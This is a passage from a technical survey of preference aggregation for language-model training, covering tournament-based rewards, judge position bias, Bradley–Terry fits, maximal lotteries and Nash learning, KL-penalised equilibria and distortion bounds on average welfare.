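| Reward | Comparisons per group sent to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking only | 0 | 46.3 |
| Round robin for every group | 28 | 51.6 |
| Answer checking, with absolute marks where all answers are right or all wrong | – | 51.3 |
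| Answer checking, with a round robin in those groups | 28 | 53.5 |
| Answer checking, with live opponents in those groups | 18 | 53.9 |

The live version matched the round robin overall, but results differed by test. It scored higher on the 2026 edition of the AIME, a US maths competition (59.0 to 54.6), and lower on the 2024 edition (63.5 to 66.7). Each edition has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to about one problem. The live version made fewer judge calls than the round robin, but its training steps took longer. Compared with answer checking alone, it cut the time per step by 27%, while the round robin cut it by 41%.

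### Hard and soft verdicts

A judge model can output a winner (a hard verdict) or a probability that one response wins (a soft verdict). In a round robin with one hard verdict per pair, a response's share of wins is its Copeland score on that judge's verdicts. Averaging the response's probabilities of winning gives a Borda score. Both are called "win rate", but they can rank different responses first.

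Suppose a judge model's probabilities match the four-response table. If the model always picks the response that is more likely to be better, A wins all three of its comparisons and comes first. If the model outputs its probabilities and the developer averages them for each response, B comes first.

Third, the judge may pick winners at random according to its probabilities. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the average result of such a comparison is the win probability. Training over many groups therefore pushes towards the Borda order, as it does with one human vote per pair. The judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, can thus change the aggregation rule. Yang and colleagues set it to zero.

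ArenaRL's judge scores both responses in a pair, but the round robin records only which score is higher. *Reasoning Arena* softens each verdict by replacing 1 and 0 with γ and 1 − γ, where γ is a constant between one half and one. In a round robin, this compresses every response's win rate by the same factor, so the win rates remain Copeland scores.

The averaging used to train NVIDIA's two Nemotron models preserves the margins between responses. However, Nemotron 3 Nano's training compares each response only twice, so a response's score depends more on which opponents it happens to get than it would in a full round robin.

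### Rescaling within the group

GRPO changes the spacing of the rewards again after aggregation. It divides them by their group's standard deviation, which gives every group the same spread however strong the judges' preferences are. For a given prompt, this has the same effect as multiplying the KL weight β by the standard deviation. A prompt on which all win probabilities are close to one half therefore moves the model as much as one with clear winners and losers.

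ArenaRL goes further: it discards the scores and keeps only the ranks. It assigns evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, then divides by the standard deviation. The table compares the resulting advantages for a group of eight responses with those from the points of a single knockout.

| Place | Evenly spaced ranks | One knockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
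| 2 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5 to 8 | −0.22 to −1.53 | −0.83 each |

A single knockout tournament strongly rewards the champion and gives every response in the bottom half the same reward. Evenly spaced ranks distinguish among the worst responses as clearly as among the best.

These numbers are the same in every group, which weakens ArenaRL's argument against absolute marks. If eight responses are equally good and the judge ranks them by coin flips, one of them still gets an advantage of 1.53 and another −1.53. Ranking keeps small differences in marks from disappearing, whether they are real or noise.

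*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rank-based advantages when a learned reward model judges subjective qualities, because the order of the model's scores is more reliable than their size. With ranks, two transforms that order the responses identically train the same policy. The choice between A, B and C would still matter, because transforms that order the responses differently train different policies.

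*Tournament-GRPO* and *Reasoning Arena* both first use min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest reward in each group and divides by the range, so that rewards run from 0 to 1. On its own, this doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO then standardizes the rewards, which removes any shift or change of scale. The scaling matters in *Tournament-GRPO* only when some responses break the required format. The method adds a separate point for correct format, and the scaling sets how much the gap in quality between the best and worst responses counts relative to that point.

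In *Reasoning Arena*, standardizing also means that preferences between equally correct solutions can change the model about as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. In a group of eight correct solutions, the judge's assessment of their reasoning produces advantages of a similar size.

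### Position bias

Judge models often favour whichever response they read first, or whichever they read second. If a pair is always shown in the same order, this bias affects the verdict and looks just like a preference.

ArenaRL has the judge compare each pair in both orders and adds the scores, which doubles the number of judge calls. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do the equivalent for probabilities. If p_ij is the judge's probability for i when i comes first, and p_ji its probability for j when j comes first, the corrected value is

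p'_ij = ½ · (p_ij + 1 − p_ji).

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both presentation orders makes the two responses' win probabilities sum to one, and gives each exactly one half when they are equally good. It also shrinks real differences if the position bias acts on the log-odds. Suppose the better response has true log-odds of 1, so it should win 73% of the time, and appearing first adds 1 to a response's log-odds. The judge then prefers the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 69%. Averaging the two log-odds, 2 and 0, would recover the true value of 1.

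*Reasoning Arena* saves judge calls by showing each pair once, in random order. Position bias then averages out over many pairs but still affects individual verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also add a mirrored copy of each result, with the responses and the outcome swapped. The copy adds the same term to the Bradley–Terry loss as the original, so it doubles the weight of the data relative to the penalty but doesn't remove any bias.

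### Different rules on the same verdicts

Few experiments apply several aggregation rules to the same verdicts. Qian and colleagues did so using verdicts from eight open-weight judge models, which compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The researchers measured how well each rule's ranking matched human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 100 means perfect agreement.

| Rule | Best single judge | All eight judges |
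|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Bradley–Terry on hard verdicts | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| Bradley–Terry on soft probabilities | 50.4 | 49.4 |

Qian and colleagues describe the position-bias correction only for the Bradley–Terry methods, so the correction probably accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows. They conclude that Bradley–Terry helps because it imposes a single consistent ranking, which is doubtful because the judges compared every pair. In that case, a Bradley–Terry fit to soft probabilities should rank the summaries in the Borda order, as an average of the same probabilities would.

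The two Bradley–Terry rows are a fairer comparison because both use corrected verdicts. For a single judge, hard verdicts give the Copeland order and soft probabilities give the Borda order. Hard verdicts agreed better with people for six of the eight judges, usually by less than two points, but soft probabilities did better when the researchers combined all eight. The researchers suggest that hard verdicts protect against erratic probabilities from a single model, and that pooling averages these errors out.

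Weighting the judges had a smaller effect. Qian and colleagues' main proposal estimates how sharply each judge distinguishes good summaries from bad ones and gives the sharper judges more influence. This raised the combined figure from 49.4 to 50.5. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tried the same idea on verdicts derived from ratings. Weighting raised the correlation on news summaries from 54.3 to 55.7 but lowered it on translations from 35.9 to 34.9.

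Yao and colleagues applied different rules to the same judge verdicts to choose answers to competition maths problems. Averaged over four competitions and three sample sizes, Bradley–Terry chose the correct answer 86.2% of the time, the Copeland score 85.0%, and Elo 80.7%. Elo, the chess rating system, updates scores after each game, so its result depends on the order of the comparisons. All three did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right about 95% of the time.

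Both studies compare rankings or selected answers, not trained models. They also score the rules against a human rating or a correct answer, and by those standards there is no particular reason for a divisive response like A to win.

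## Comparison as a game when no response beats all others

In the tournaments used for training, a response's opponents are whatever else the model happens to write. A stricter test compares a policy with the opponent that does best against it. Write P(π beats π') for the chance that a judge prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π'. The aim is then the policy π that maximizes

min P(π beats π'), taken over all policies π'.

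No policy can push this minimum above one half, because it always ties with a copy of itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that, with finitely many responses, some policy reaches one half, so nothing beats it on average. To find it, we only have to check opponents that always write the same response, since a mixed opponent's result is an average of theirs. The policy must satisfy

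Σ π(i)·P_ij ≥ 1/2, summed over i, for every response j,

where P_ii counts as one half.

In the four-response example, the solution is to always write A. If a policy wrote anything else even occasionally, an opponent that always wrote A would win more than half of the comparisons. B's and C's large wins over D, which put them first under other rules, don't affect the solution because an optimal opponent would never write D.

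### A cycle of three responses

Suppose X beats Y with probability 0.90, Y beats Z with probability 0.60, and Z beats X with probability 0.60. Then no response beats both of the others.

| | vs X | vs Y | vs Z | Mean win probability | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Y | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.50 | 1 |

X ranks first under both the Borda count and mean log-odds, while all three responses tie under the Copeland score. But a policy that always writes X loses 60% of its comparisons with Z, and a policy that always writes either of the other two also loses most of its comparisons with some other response.

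Let x, y and z be the probabilities of writing each response. The policy has to break even against all three opponents:

- Against X, it gains from Z and loses from Y, so 0.10z = 0.40y.
- Against Y, it gains from X and loses from Z, so 0.40x = 0.10z.
- Against Z, it gains from Y and loses from X, so 0.10y = 0.10x.

In the solution, the policy writes X 1/6 of the time, Y 1/6 and Z 2/3. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Z gets the largest share because the contest between X and Y is lopsided. If the policy wrote Y often, X would beat the policy easily, and only a little X is needed to counter Y. The policy can write Z often because Z's only defeat is narrow.

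A response's share can fall when it wins more often. If X beat Y 99% of the time instead of 90%, X's share would fall from 16.7% to 14.5%, and Z's would rise to 71%. This can't happen to a response's score under any average over fixed opponents.

The cycle is also more extreme than a pool of consistent judges could produce. If every judge had a complete ranking, at least 0.90 + 0.60 − 1 = 50% would have to prefer X to Z, but only 40% do. Nor could the cycle come from a judge who switched between several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suspect language models do. It would require some judges whose own preferences are circular, or different judges for different pairs. A milder cycle requires neither. If 40% of judges rank the responses X, Y, Z, another 40% rank them Z, X, Y, and 20% rank them Y, Z, X, then X beats Y with probability 0.80 and the other two contests stay at 0.60. The game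 then gives X and Y 20% each and Z 60%.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed the theory in 1984. Others rediscovered it under different names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it the von Neumann winner.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models. They trained a preference model, which predicts how likely a judge is to prefer one response to another, and then looked for a policy that no other policy beats. Two players who both use such a policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that Nash learning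 and maximal lotteries have the same solution when there is no penalty for moving away from the old model. The result still holds when some judges are indifferent, as long as those judges pick at random.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the rule partly because of a proof that it is the only rule with random outcomes that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. It also ignores exact copies of a response, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. If someone adds a near-copy of A that does equally well against B, C and D but that 50.1% of judges prefer to A, all the probability moves to the near-copy. This particular shift is harmless because the two responses are almost the same.

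### How self-play approaches the solution

A language model can write far too many responses for anyone to solve the game directly, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes with its own responses. One round of a standard method sets

new π(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(s(y)/η),

where s(y) is y's mean win probability against the current policy and a larger η means smaller steps.

In the three-response cycle with η = 0.1, the policy starts by producing each response equally often. X wins 60% of its comparisons with this policy, so after one round the policy produces X 67% of the time, Z 24% and Y 9%. Z now does best, winning 56% of its comparisons, and its share grows. Once Z is common, Y does best, so the policy keeps circling the solution instead of settling on it.

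With small enough steps, the average of all the policies produced during training does approach the solution. But to use that average, a developer would have to keep every past version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the optimization as more delicate than in RLHF and says it needs cautious updates for the final model to converge.

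Munos and colleagues proposed two remedies. Nash-MD plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, while Nash-EMA uses a running average of past models. When the blend's weight on the reference policy is 0, Nash-MD is plain self-play. Raising the weight moves it from the game toward the Borda count, until at 1 it always plays against the reference policy and the target is an ordinary mean win probability.

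Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse an "optimistic" update, which uses the last two rounds to predict the next. They prove that the final policy itself converges to the original equilibrium, eventually at a geometric rate, provided that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The three-response cycle meets this condition, but the four-response example does not, because its solution gives all the probability to A. The condition fails whenever a single response loses to all the others, which is a serious restriction because a model can produce nonsense responses.

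### What the KL penalty changes

Most practical versions keep the trained model near the old one by changing the payoff to

P(π beats π') − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

The game now penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that Nash-MD's final policy converges to it. The equilibrium satisfies the usual formula for a penalized policy, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β), except that s(y) is now y's mean win probability against π itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists use for players who choose better options more often but not always.

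The drawback is that some opponent can now beat the trained policy. The table shows the three-response cycle for an old model that writes all three responses equally often.

| KL weight β | X | Y | Z | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 52.6% |

The penalty also leaves weak responses with some probability. In the four-response example with β = 0.1, the equilibrium is the policy found earlier for opponents drawn from the model, which gives A only 42%. At 0.008, the weight Munos and colleagues chose for their main comparisons, A would get about 99%. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines separate measures of distance from equilibrium for the games with and without the penalty. This is sensible because a method can solve the penalized game exactly and still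 be some distance from a maximal lottery.

One reply is that a developer who wants to stay near the reference policy should only care about opponents that also stay near it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore limit both players to policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The solution then at least ties with every policy inside the limit. They also prove that the game's worst-case guarantee on average welfare still holds under this restriction.

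### Which transforms keep the guarantees

The payoff can be a function of the win probability instead of the win probability itself. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study games in which the model maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) and its opponent minimizes it. They let Ψ be any function and assume that no two responses are exactly tied.

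When there is no Condorcet winner, we can look for the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. In the four-response example, it contains only A. In the three-response cycle, it contains X, Y and Z, and adding a response W that lost to all three would not change it.

All three of their conditions require Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below one half. The rest differs:

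| What the solution does | Further condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Writes only the Condorcet winner, if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above one half |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| Stays within the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, although the last two results assume that Ψ has no jump at one half.

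The sufficiency proof for a Condorcet winner is short and doesn't depend on the size of the majorities. If the model always writes the winner, its payoff is at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent. If it ever writes something else, its payoff is below Ψ(1/2) against an opponent that always writes the winner.

The model could copy any mixture of responses its opponent uses. The payoffs would then come in pairs, Ψ(t) and Ψ(1 − t), which average at least Ψ(1/2) under the second condition, so the best policy must guarantee at least Ψ(1/2). A single response that loses to some rival can't guarantee that much, so the best policy has to mix responses when every response loses to some rival.

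Some reasonable-looking payoffs fail, such as the logarithm of the win probability, log P, used instead of the log-odds. Suppose three responses form a cycle with 90% majorities, and each beats a fourth response with a 51% majority. Against a random member of the cycle, itself included, each of the three averages (log 0.9 + log 0.1 + log 0.5)/3 = −1.03, because a heavy defeat lowers log P much more than a heavy win raises it. The fourth response gets log 0.49 = −0.71 against each of the three. The solution to the game is therefore to always write the fourth response, even though it loses to all the others.

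Squaring the win probability errs in the other direction. It mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner, but it can also select responses outside the Smith set. In one example, six responses form two cycles of three, again with 90% majorities within each cycle, and each response in the upper cycle beats each response in the lower one with a 51% majority. Squaring then selects a response from the lower cycle 45% of the time.

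The identity and log-odds transforms meet all three conditions. A step function has a jump at one half, so the last two theorems don't cover it, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it also mixes and stays within the Smith set. In the three-response cycle, the choice among them still affects the shares:

| Payoff | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Log-odds | 13% | 13% | 73% |
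| Step function | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Even so, the transform matters much less in the game than with fixed opponents, where it determined how far B's and C's big wins over D made up for their narrow defeats. In the game, the opponent chooses its responses and avoids poor ones, so big wins over poor responses don't count when one response beats all the others. The transform only affects how the policy divides its probability within the Smith set.

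Shi and colleagues conclude that the game is robust to errors in the preference model, as long as the model gets the direction of each majority right. This is true, but the model can easily get the direction of a narrow majority wrong. If it put A's win rate against B at 0.49 instead of 0.55, the solution would change from always writing A to always writing B.

They also warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) sum to one, which can put the solution outside the Smith set. Averaging over both presentation orders, which corrects position bias, also makes the two probabilities sum to one.

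### Matching a target distribution

Mixing is a weak form of diversity. If 51% of judges prefer one of two responses, the game writes that response every time. Some researchers would prefer a policy that writes it 51% of the time. When Bradley–Terry holds, this idea, called preference matching, sets the target

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')), summed over all responses y'.

Shi and colleagues prove that no practical payoff makes π\* the only solution for every possible target. They require a practical payoff to be a constant for a tie and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities, since a comparison of two responses reveals only that ratio. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the number of possible responses.

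They also show that the last restriction is essential. One payoff that matches the target gives the model −π\*(y')/π\*(y) when it writes y and its opponent writes y', plus n, the number of possible responses, when the two responses are the same. But for a language model, n is unknown and enormous.

The theorem is about the game without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the equilibrium is exactly π\* if Bradley–Terry holds, the payoff is the log-odds, β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. This is because the average log-odds of y against any policy is then r(y) minus a constant. Ordinary RLHF with the same β and reference policy also gives π\*, so the penalty, rather than the game, produces the match.

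### Experiments on language models

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on a small scale by training Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with self-play, using 2,048 artificial comparisons per experiment.

In the first experiment, three fifths of the simulated judges ranked blue over red over green, and the rest ranked red over green over blue. RLHF learned to answer red, the Borda winner, while self-play learned to answer blue, the majority's first choice. Without green, both answered blue. In the last experiment, the judges' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle. Self-play answered with each colour about a third of the time, but RLHF always answered green.

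These results confirm that the two methods follow the rules that theory predicts, but they don't show that one rule is better. The RLHF result for the cycle is weak evidence about aggregation because all three colours had the same Borda score, so chance differences in the fitted rewards decided the winner. A stronger KL penalty would have kept the answers more varied.

In the original Nash-learning experiments on text summarization, the best-known version of Nash-MD put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that this version's summaries beat those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The two methods differ in both the objective and the learned judge, since Nash-MD uses a preference model and RLHF uses a reward model.

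Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) give the cleanest comparison with the Borda count in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. They leave the language model unchanged. In their method, Best-of-Nash, the model writes 64 responses to each prompt, a preference model compares every pair, and a linear program solves the resulting game. Their Borda version uses the same pairwise comparisons but picks the response with the highest mean win probability. A separate judge model then compares the chosen responses with reference responses on 100 prompts per dataset, with a draw counted as half a win.

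| Dataset | No selection | Borda | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The game is ahead on all three datasets, but a one-point gap on 100 prompts is a single extra win. Both rules improve on no selection by far more than they differ from each other. One reason is that they often choose the same response. Hosseini and colleagues found that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8% of the samples they checked. They describe the remaining samples as having no Condorcet winner, but some could have one that the Borda count missed, as in the four-response example. It would be useful to know how many samples were of each kind.

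In another test, they trained a reward model and a preference model from the same base model on the same data. With 128 responses to choose from, the game's selections won 68% of comparisons and the reward model's won 64%. They also fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD, which raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, whereas Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% with the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lasted only one pass through the data, so 41.5% is unlikely to be the best Nash-MD could do.

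In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method from 2024. In each of three rounds, the model being trained writes five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, writes a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six from 0 to 6. The method keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least a set margin, usually two points, and trains the model on them with the DPO loss.

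Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge, and each result comes from a single run. Answers also grew much longer, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters on average for Mistral.

The improvement probably doesn't come from the game formulation. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from a separate Llama run cut the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. More fundamentally, the method gives each answer a single score before forming pairs, so the pairs for a prompt can never contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test intransitive preferences or evaluate the average of the successive policies, to which the convergence proof applies.

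Other published scores are inconclusive. Tsai and colleagues cite scores on the public version of the same benchmark of 42.6% for INPO, a game-based method, and 44.7% for SimPO, which doesn't use a game, but the two methods started from different versions of Llama 3 8B.

### Cost and randomized answers

A reward model needs 64 calls to score 64 responses, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. Hosseini and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest choosing which pairs to compare. Their second algorithm replaces the linear program with a series of simple updates, which reduces computing time but not the number of comparisons. Training needs fewer comparisons per response, because a few opponents from the current policy are enough for a noisy estimate of a response's win rate. Tsai and colleagues' runs took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 chips and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Most of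 that went to generating, scoring and training on new responses, which other methods that keep collecting data also have to do.

The accuracy guarantees are weaker than those for a single reward. Hosseini and colleagues measure a policy's shortfall by its duality gap, which here is twice the best opponent's win rate against it, minus one. A policy that always writes X in the cycle has a gap of 0.2. They prove that the gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the old model's rarest response. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If ε is 0.01 and the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the bound is 30,000, although the gap can never exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for a real language model, and the evidence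 for the method comes from experiments.

A more basic objection is that the solution is random. In the cycle, it gives Y one time in six, even though 90% of judges prefer X to Y. A user who gets Y has reason to complain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard mixing as the honest response to a lack of consensus, and any fixed answer would leave a majority preferring something else. Language models usually sample their answers anyway, so there is already some variation between users.

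The randomness doesn't protect minorities, though, because it appears only when no response beats all the others. In the four-response example, the resulting policy gives everyone A, including the 45% who rank it last. A second answer from the same policy wouldn't help them, because it would also be A. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) extends the game to more players, for models that offer several answers to choose from, but notes that self-play isn't generally guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in these larger games.

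## How far each rule can fall short of average welfare

The scores and the game use only how often judges prefer one response to another, not how much each judge gains. Distortion measures how far this can reduce average welfare. Suppose every judge has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A rule's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the rule selects, in the worst case over all possible pools of judges. A distortion of 2 means the rule always delivers at least half of the best possible average.

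### Why comparisons lose the strength of preferences

In the four-response example, 55% of judges rank A first and 45% rank it last, and no judge ever wavers. Here are two sets of utilities that fit those rankings:

- A's supporters hardly care. They value A at 0.01 and everything else at almost 0, while its opponents value A at 0 and the other responses at almost 1. A averages 0.0055 and B about 0.45, roughly 80 times as much.
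- A's supporters value A at 1 and everything else at almost 0, while its opponents value every response at almost 0. A averages 0.55, and B and C are nearly worthless.

Both cases produce the same votes. In both, the Copeland score picks A, mean win probability picks B, and mean log-odds picks C, so each rule can fall far short of the best average welfare. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number makes the first ratio as large as we like, and the second ratio has no upper limit either.

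Gölz and colleagues get finite limits by assuming that judges choose less reliably when they care less. Each judge picks y over y' with probability

σ(s·(u(y) − u(y'))),

where u is that judge's own utility and s is the choice sharpness, a number shared by all judges and unrelated to the scores s(y). Each judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, but the pool generally doesn't. If a judge picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.6. All the figures below use this value unless they give another.

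When choices are noisy, win rates retain some of the lost information about how strongly people prefer a response. With the first set of utilities, people who slightly prefer A would pick it over B only 51% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would pick B 99% of the time. A's win rate against B would fall from 55% to 29%, and A would no longer look like the best response.

If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility, we could recover differences in average utility exactly from the votes, even with one vote per judge. But σ flattens out as the difference grows. A judge who gains 1 from a response chooses it with probability 0.49 above one half, while ten judges who gain 0.1 each choose it with probability 0.113 above one half, which adds up to 1.13. The total gain in utility is the same, but the ten weak preferences together count 2.3 times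 as much as the strong one.

### A limit that applies to every rule

This flattening limits what any rule can achieve. Suppose 18.7% of judges value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining judges value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every contest then splits exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but the votes don't distinguish between them, so no rule can find the special response among many except by luck.

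Lowering 0.1 towards zero, and adjusting the shares to keep the contests even, raises the ratio from 2.30 to its limit,

F = (s/4)/(σ(s) − 1/2) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each judge gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below F for large numbers of responses. With several comparisons per judge, a rule could in principle exploit patterns within one person's answers. The limit still applies to any rule that rarely selects a response that loses every contest by majority.

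The Nash approach reaches this limit exactly. Write U for average utility. The curve σ(s·d) is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is s/4, and it rises by σ(s) − 1/2 between d = 0 and d = 1. It follows that

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4)·U(x) − (σ(s) − 1/2)·U(y).

If x at least ties with y, the left side is not negative, so U(y) is at most F times U(x). The same holds for mixtures of responses. The Nash policy at least ties with every policy it is compared with, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most F.

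The same proof covers the game with a KL limit. If the game has a KL penalty instead, the trained policy achieves at least 1/F of the best average utility among policies at least as close to the reference as it is.

### Borda and Copeland

A Borda winner may lose to the response with the highest average utility, so the inequality doesn't apply directly to that pair. Gölz and colleagues applied the inequality twice and got an upper bound of F², or 5.50. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a bound of 2F, or 4.69, for both Borda and Copeland. For Borda, this is lower than the older bound only when judges are fairly decisive, with s above about 3.8.

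The Copeland winner either beats the best response by majority or beats some middle response that beats the best one. In the second case, if the middle response has at least half the best response's average utility, applying the inequality once shows that the winner has at least 1/(2F) of the best response's average utility. If the middle response has less than half, Alipour and Goyal reach the same bound by comparing how the winner and the best response each do against the middle response.

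Neither paper bounds the distortion for mean log-odds, but the same inequality gives a rough bound. Under this model, the magnitude of the pooled log-odds is always between 4 and 4F times that of P − 1/2. Allowing for this range gives a distortion of at most F⁴, or about 30, though the true worst case may be much lower.

| Rule, without a KL limit | Upper bound | At s = 4.6 | Worst case is at least |
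|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | F | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Borda count | 2F | 4.69 | 3.15 |
| Copeland score | 2F | 4.69 | 3.15 |
| Mean log-odds | F⁴ | 30 | 2.34 |

The figure of 3.15 comes from substituting s = 4.6 into the two papers' constructions. The Borda case requires one response to appear in most comparisons or to have many copies. The Copeland case is a cycle of three responses in which the tie-breaking order happens to favour a poor one.

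None of the upper bounds grows with the number of responses, which is essential for a language model. Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Alipour and Goyal show that picking the response with the most first-place rankings can be about 48 times worse than picking the best response once there are 99 or more responses, because similar good responses split the vote.

Xiao and colleagues' strongest requirement is roughly that a policy write each response as often as judges rank it first. The distortion of such a policy can also grow with the number of responses. Suppose ten equal groups each value their own favourite at 1, the other groups' favourites at 0, and a compromise at 0.9. If judges choose reliably, the policy almost never writes the compromise, and the average utility is about 0.1 instead of the 0.9 the compromise would give, even though the compromise would beat every favourite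 by a majority of nine to one.

For large s, F is close to s/2. Alipour and Goyal prove that no deterministic rule based on majorities, or on margins rounded to a fixed precision, can guarantee a distortion much below 5s/8. Maximal lotteries do better than such rules because they can randomize.

### How the KL limit can mislead reward training

Without a KL limit, RLHF ends up writing the Borda winner, so the Borda bounds apply. With a limit, Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with s. The same is true of DPO, which has the same optimum. A small version of their construction has three responses:

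| | Utility for 4% of judges | Utility for 96% | Average utility | Chance of beating Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.2 | 0.192 | 4.4% |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 4.9% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.960 | – |

Judges prefer X to Y 69% of the time. But suppose the developer draws Z 98% of the time for comparisons, and X and Y 1% each. The fitted rewards for X and Y then depend almost entirely on how they do against Z. Y does slightly better because its few supporters reliably pick it over Z, while the majority's mild liking for X has little effect on comparisons with Z. Y therefore gets a slightly higher reward than X.

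This would do no harm if the model could always write Z, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility, but the KL limit can prevent that. Suppose the old model writes X and Y about half the time each and Z almost never, and the KL limit is log 2, which is just enough to move all the probability to X or all of it to Y. As Z's probability under the old model shrinks to zero, RLHF moves all the probability to Y, although X's average utility is 4.8 times as high. If the majority values X at less than 0.2, and the minority is correspondingly smaller, the ratio can rise to about 7.3. It approaches 10.8 only if the developer also draws Z almost every time.

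The two fitted rewards differ by only about 0.03. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify reward errors that look minor, and this case is an extreme example of this.

In this construction, RLHF falls short of the best policy by a factor close to 4.8 only if the old model writes Z far less often than one time in 10⁵⁰. If it wrote Z one time in a million, RLHF would use most of its KL budget on Z and fall short by a factor of only about 1.2. The developer must also draw most comparisons from responses that the old model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to common practice.

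### When developers choose pairs together

The results so far assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. If the choice of one depends on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even without a KL limit.

The proof builds a long chain of responses for three equal groups of judges. The first response is worth 0.333 to every group. The second is worth 0 to one group and 0.49 to each of the other two, so average utility falls to 0.326, but judges prefer it to the first 51% of the time. Each later response is worth nothing to whichever group liked the previous one most, and the other two groups together gain a little less than that group loses. Judges narrowly prefer each response to the one before it, while average utility falls towards zero.

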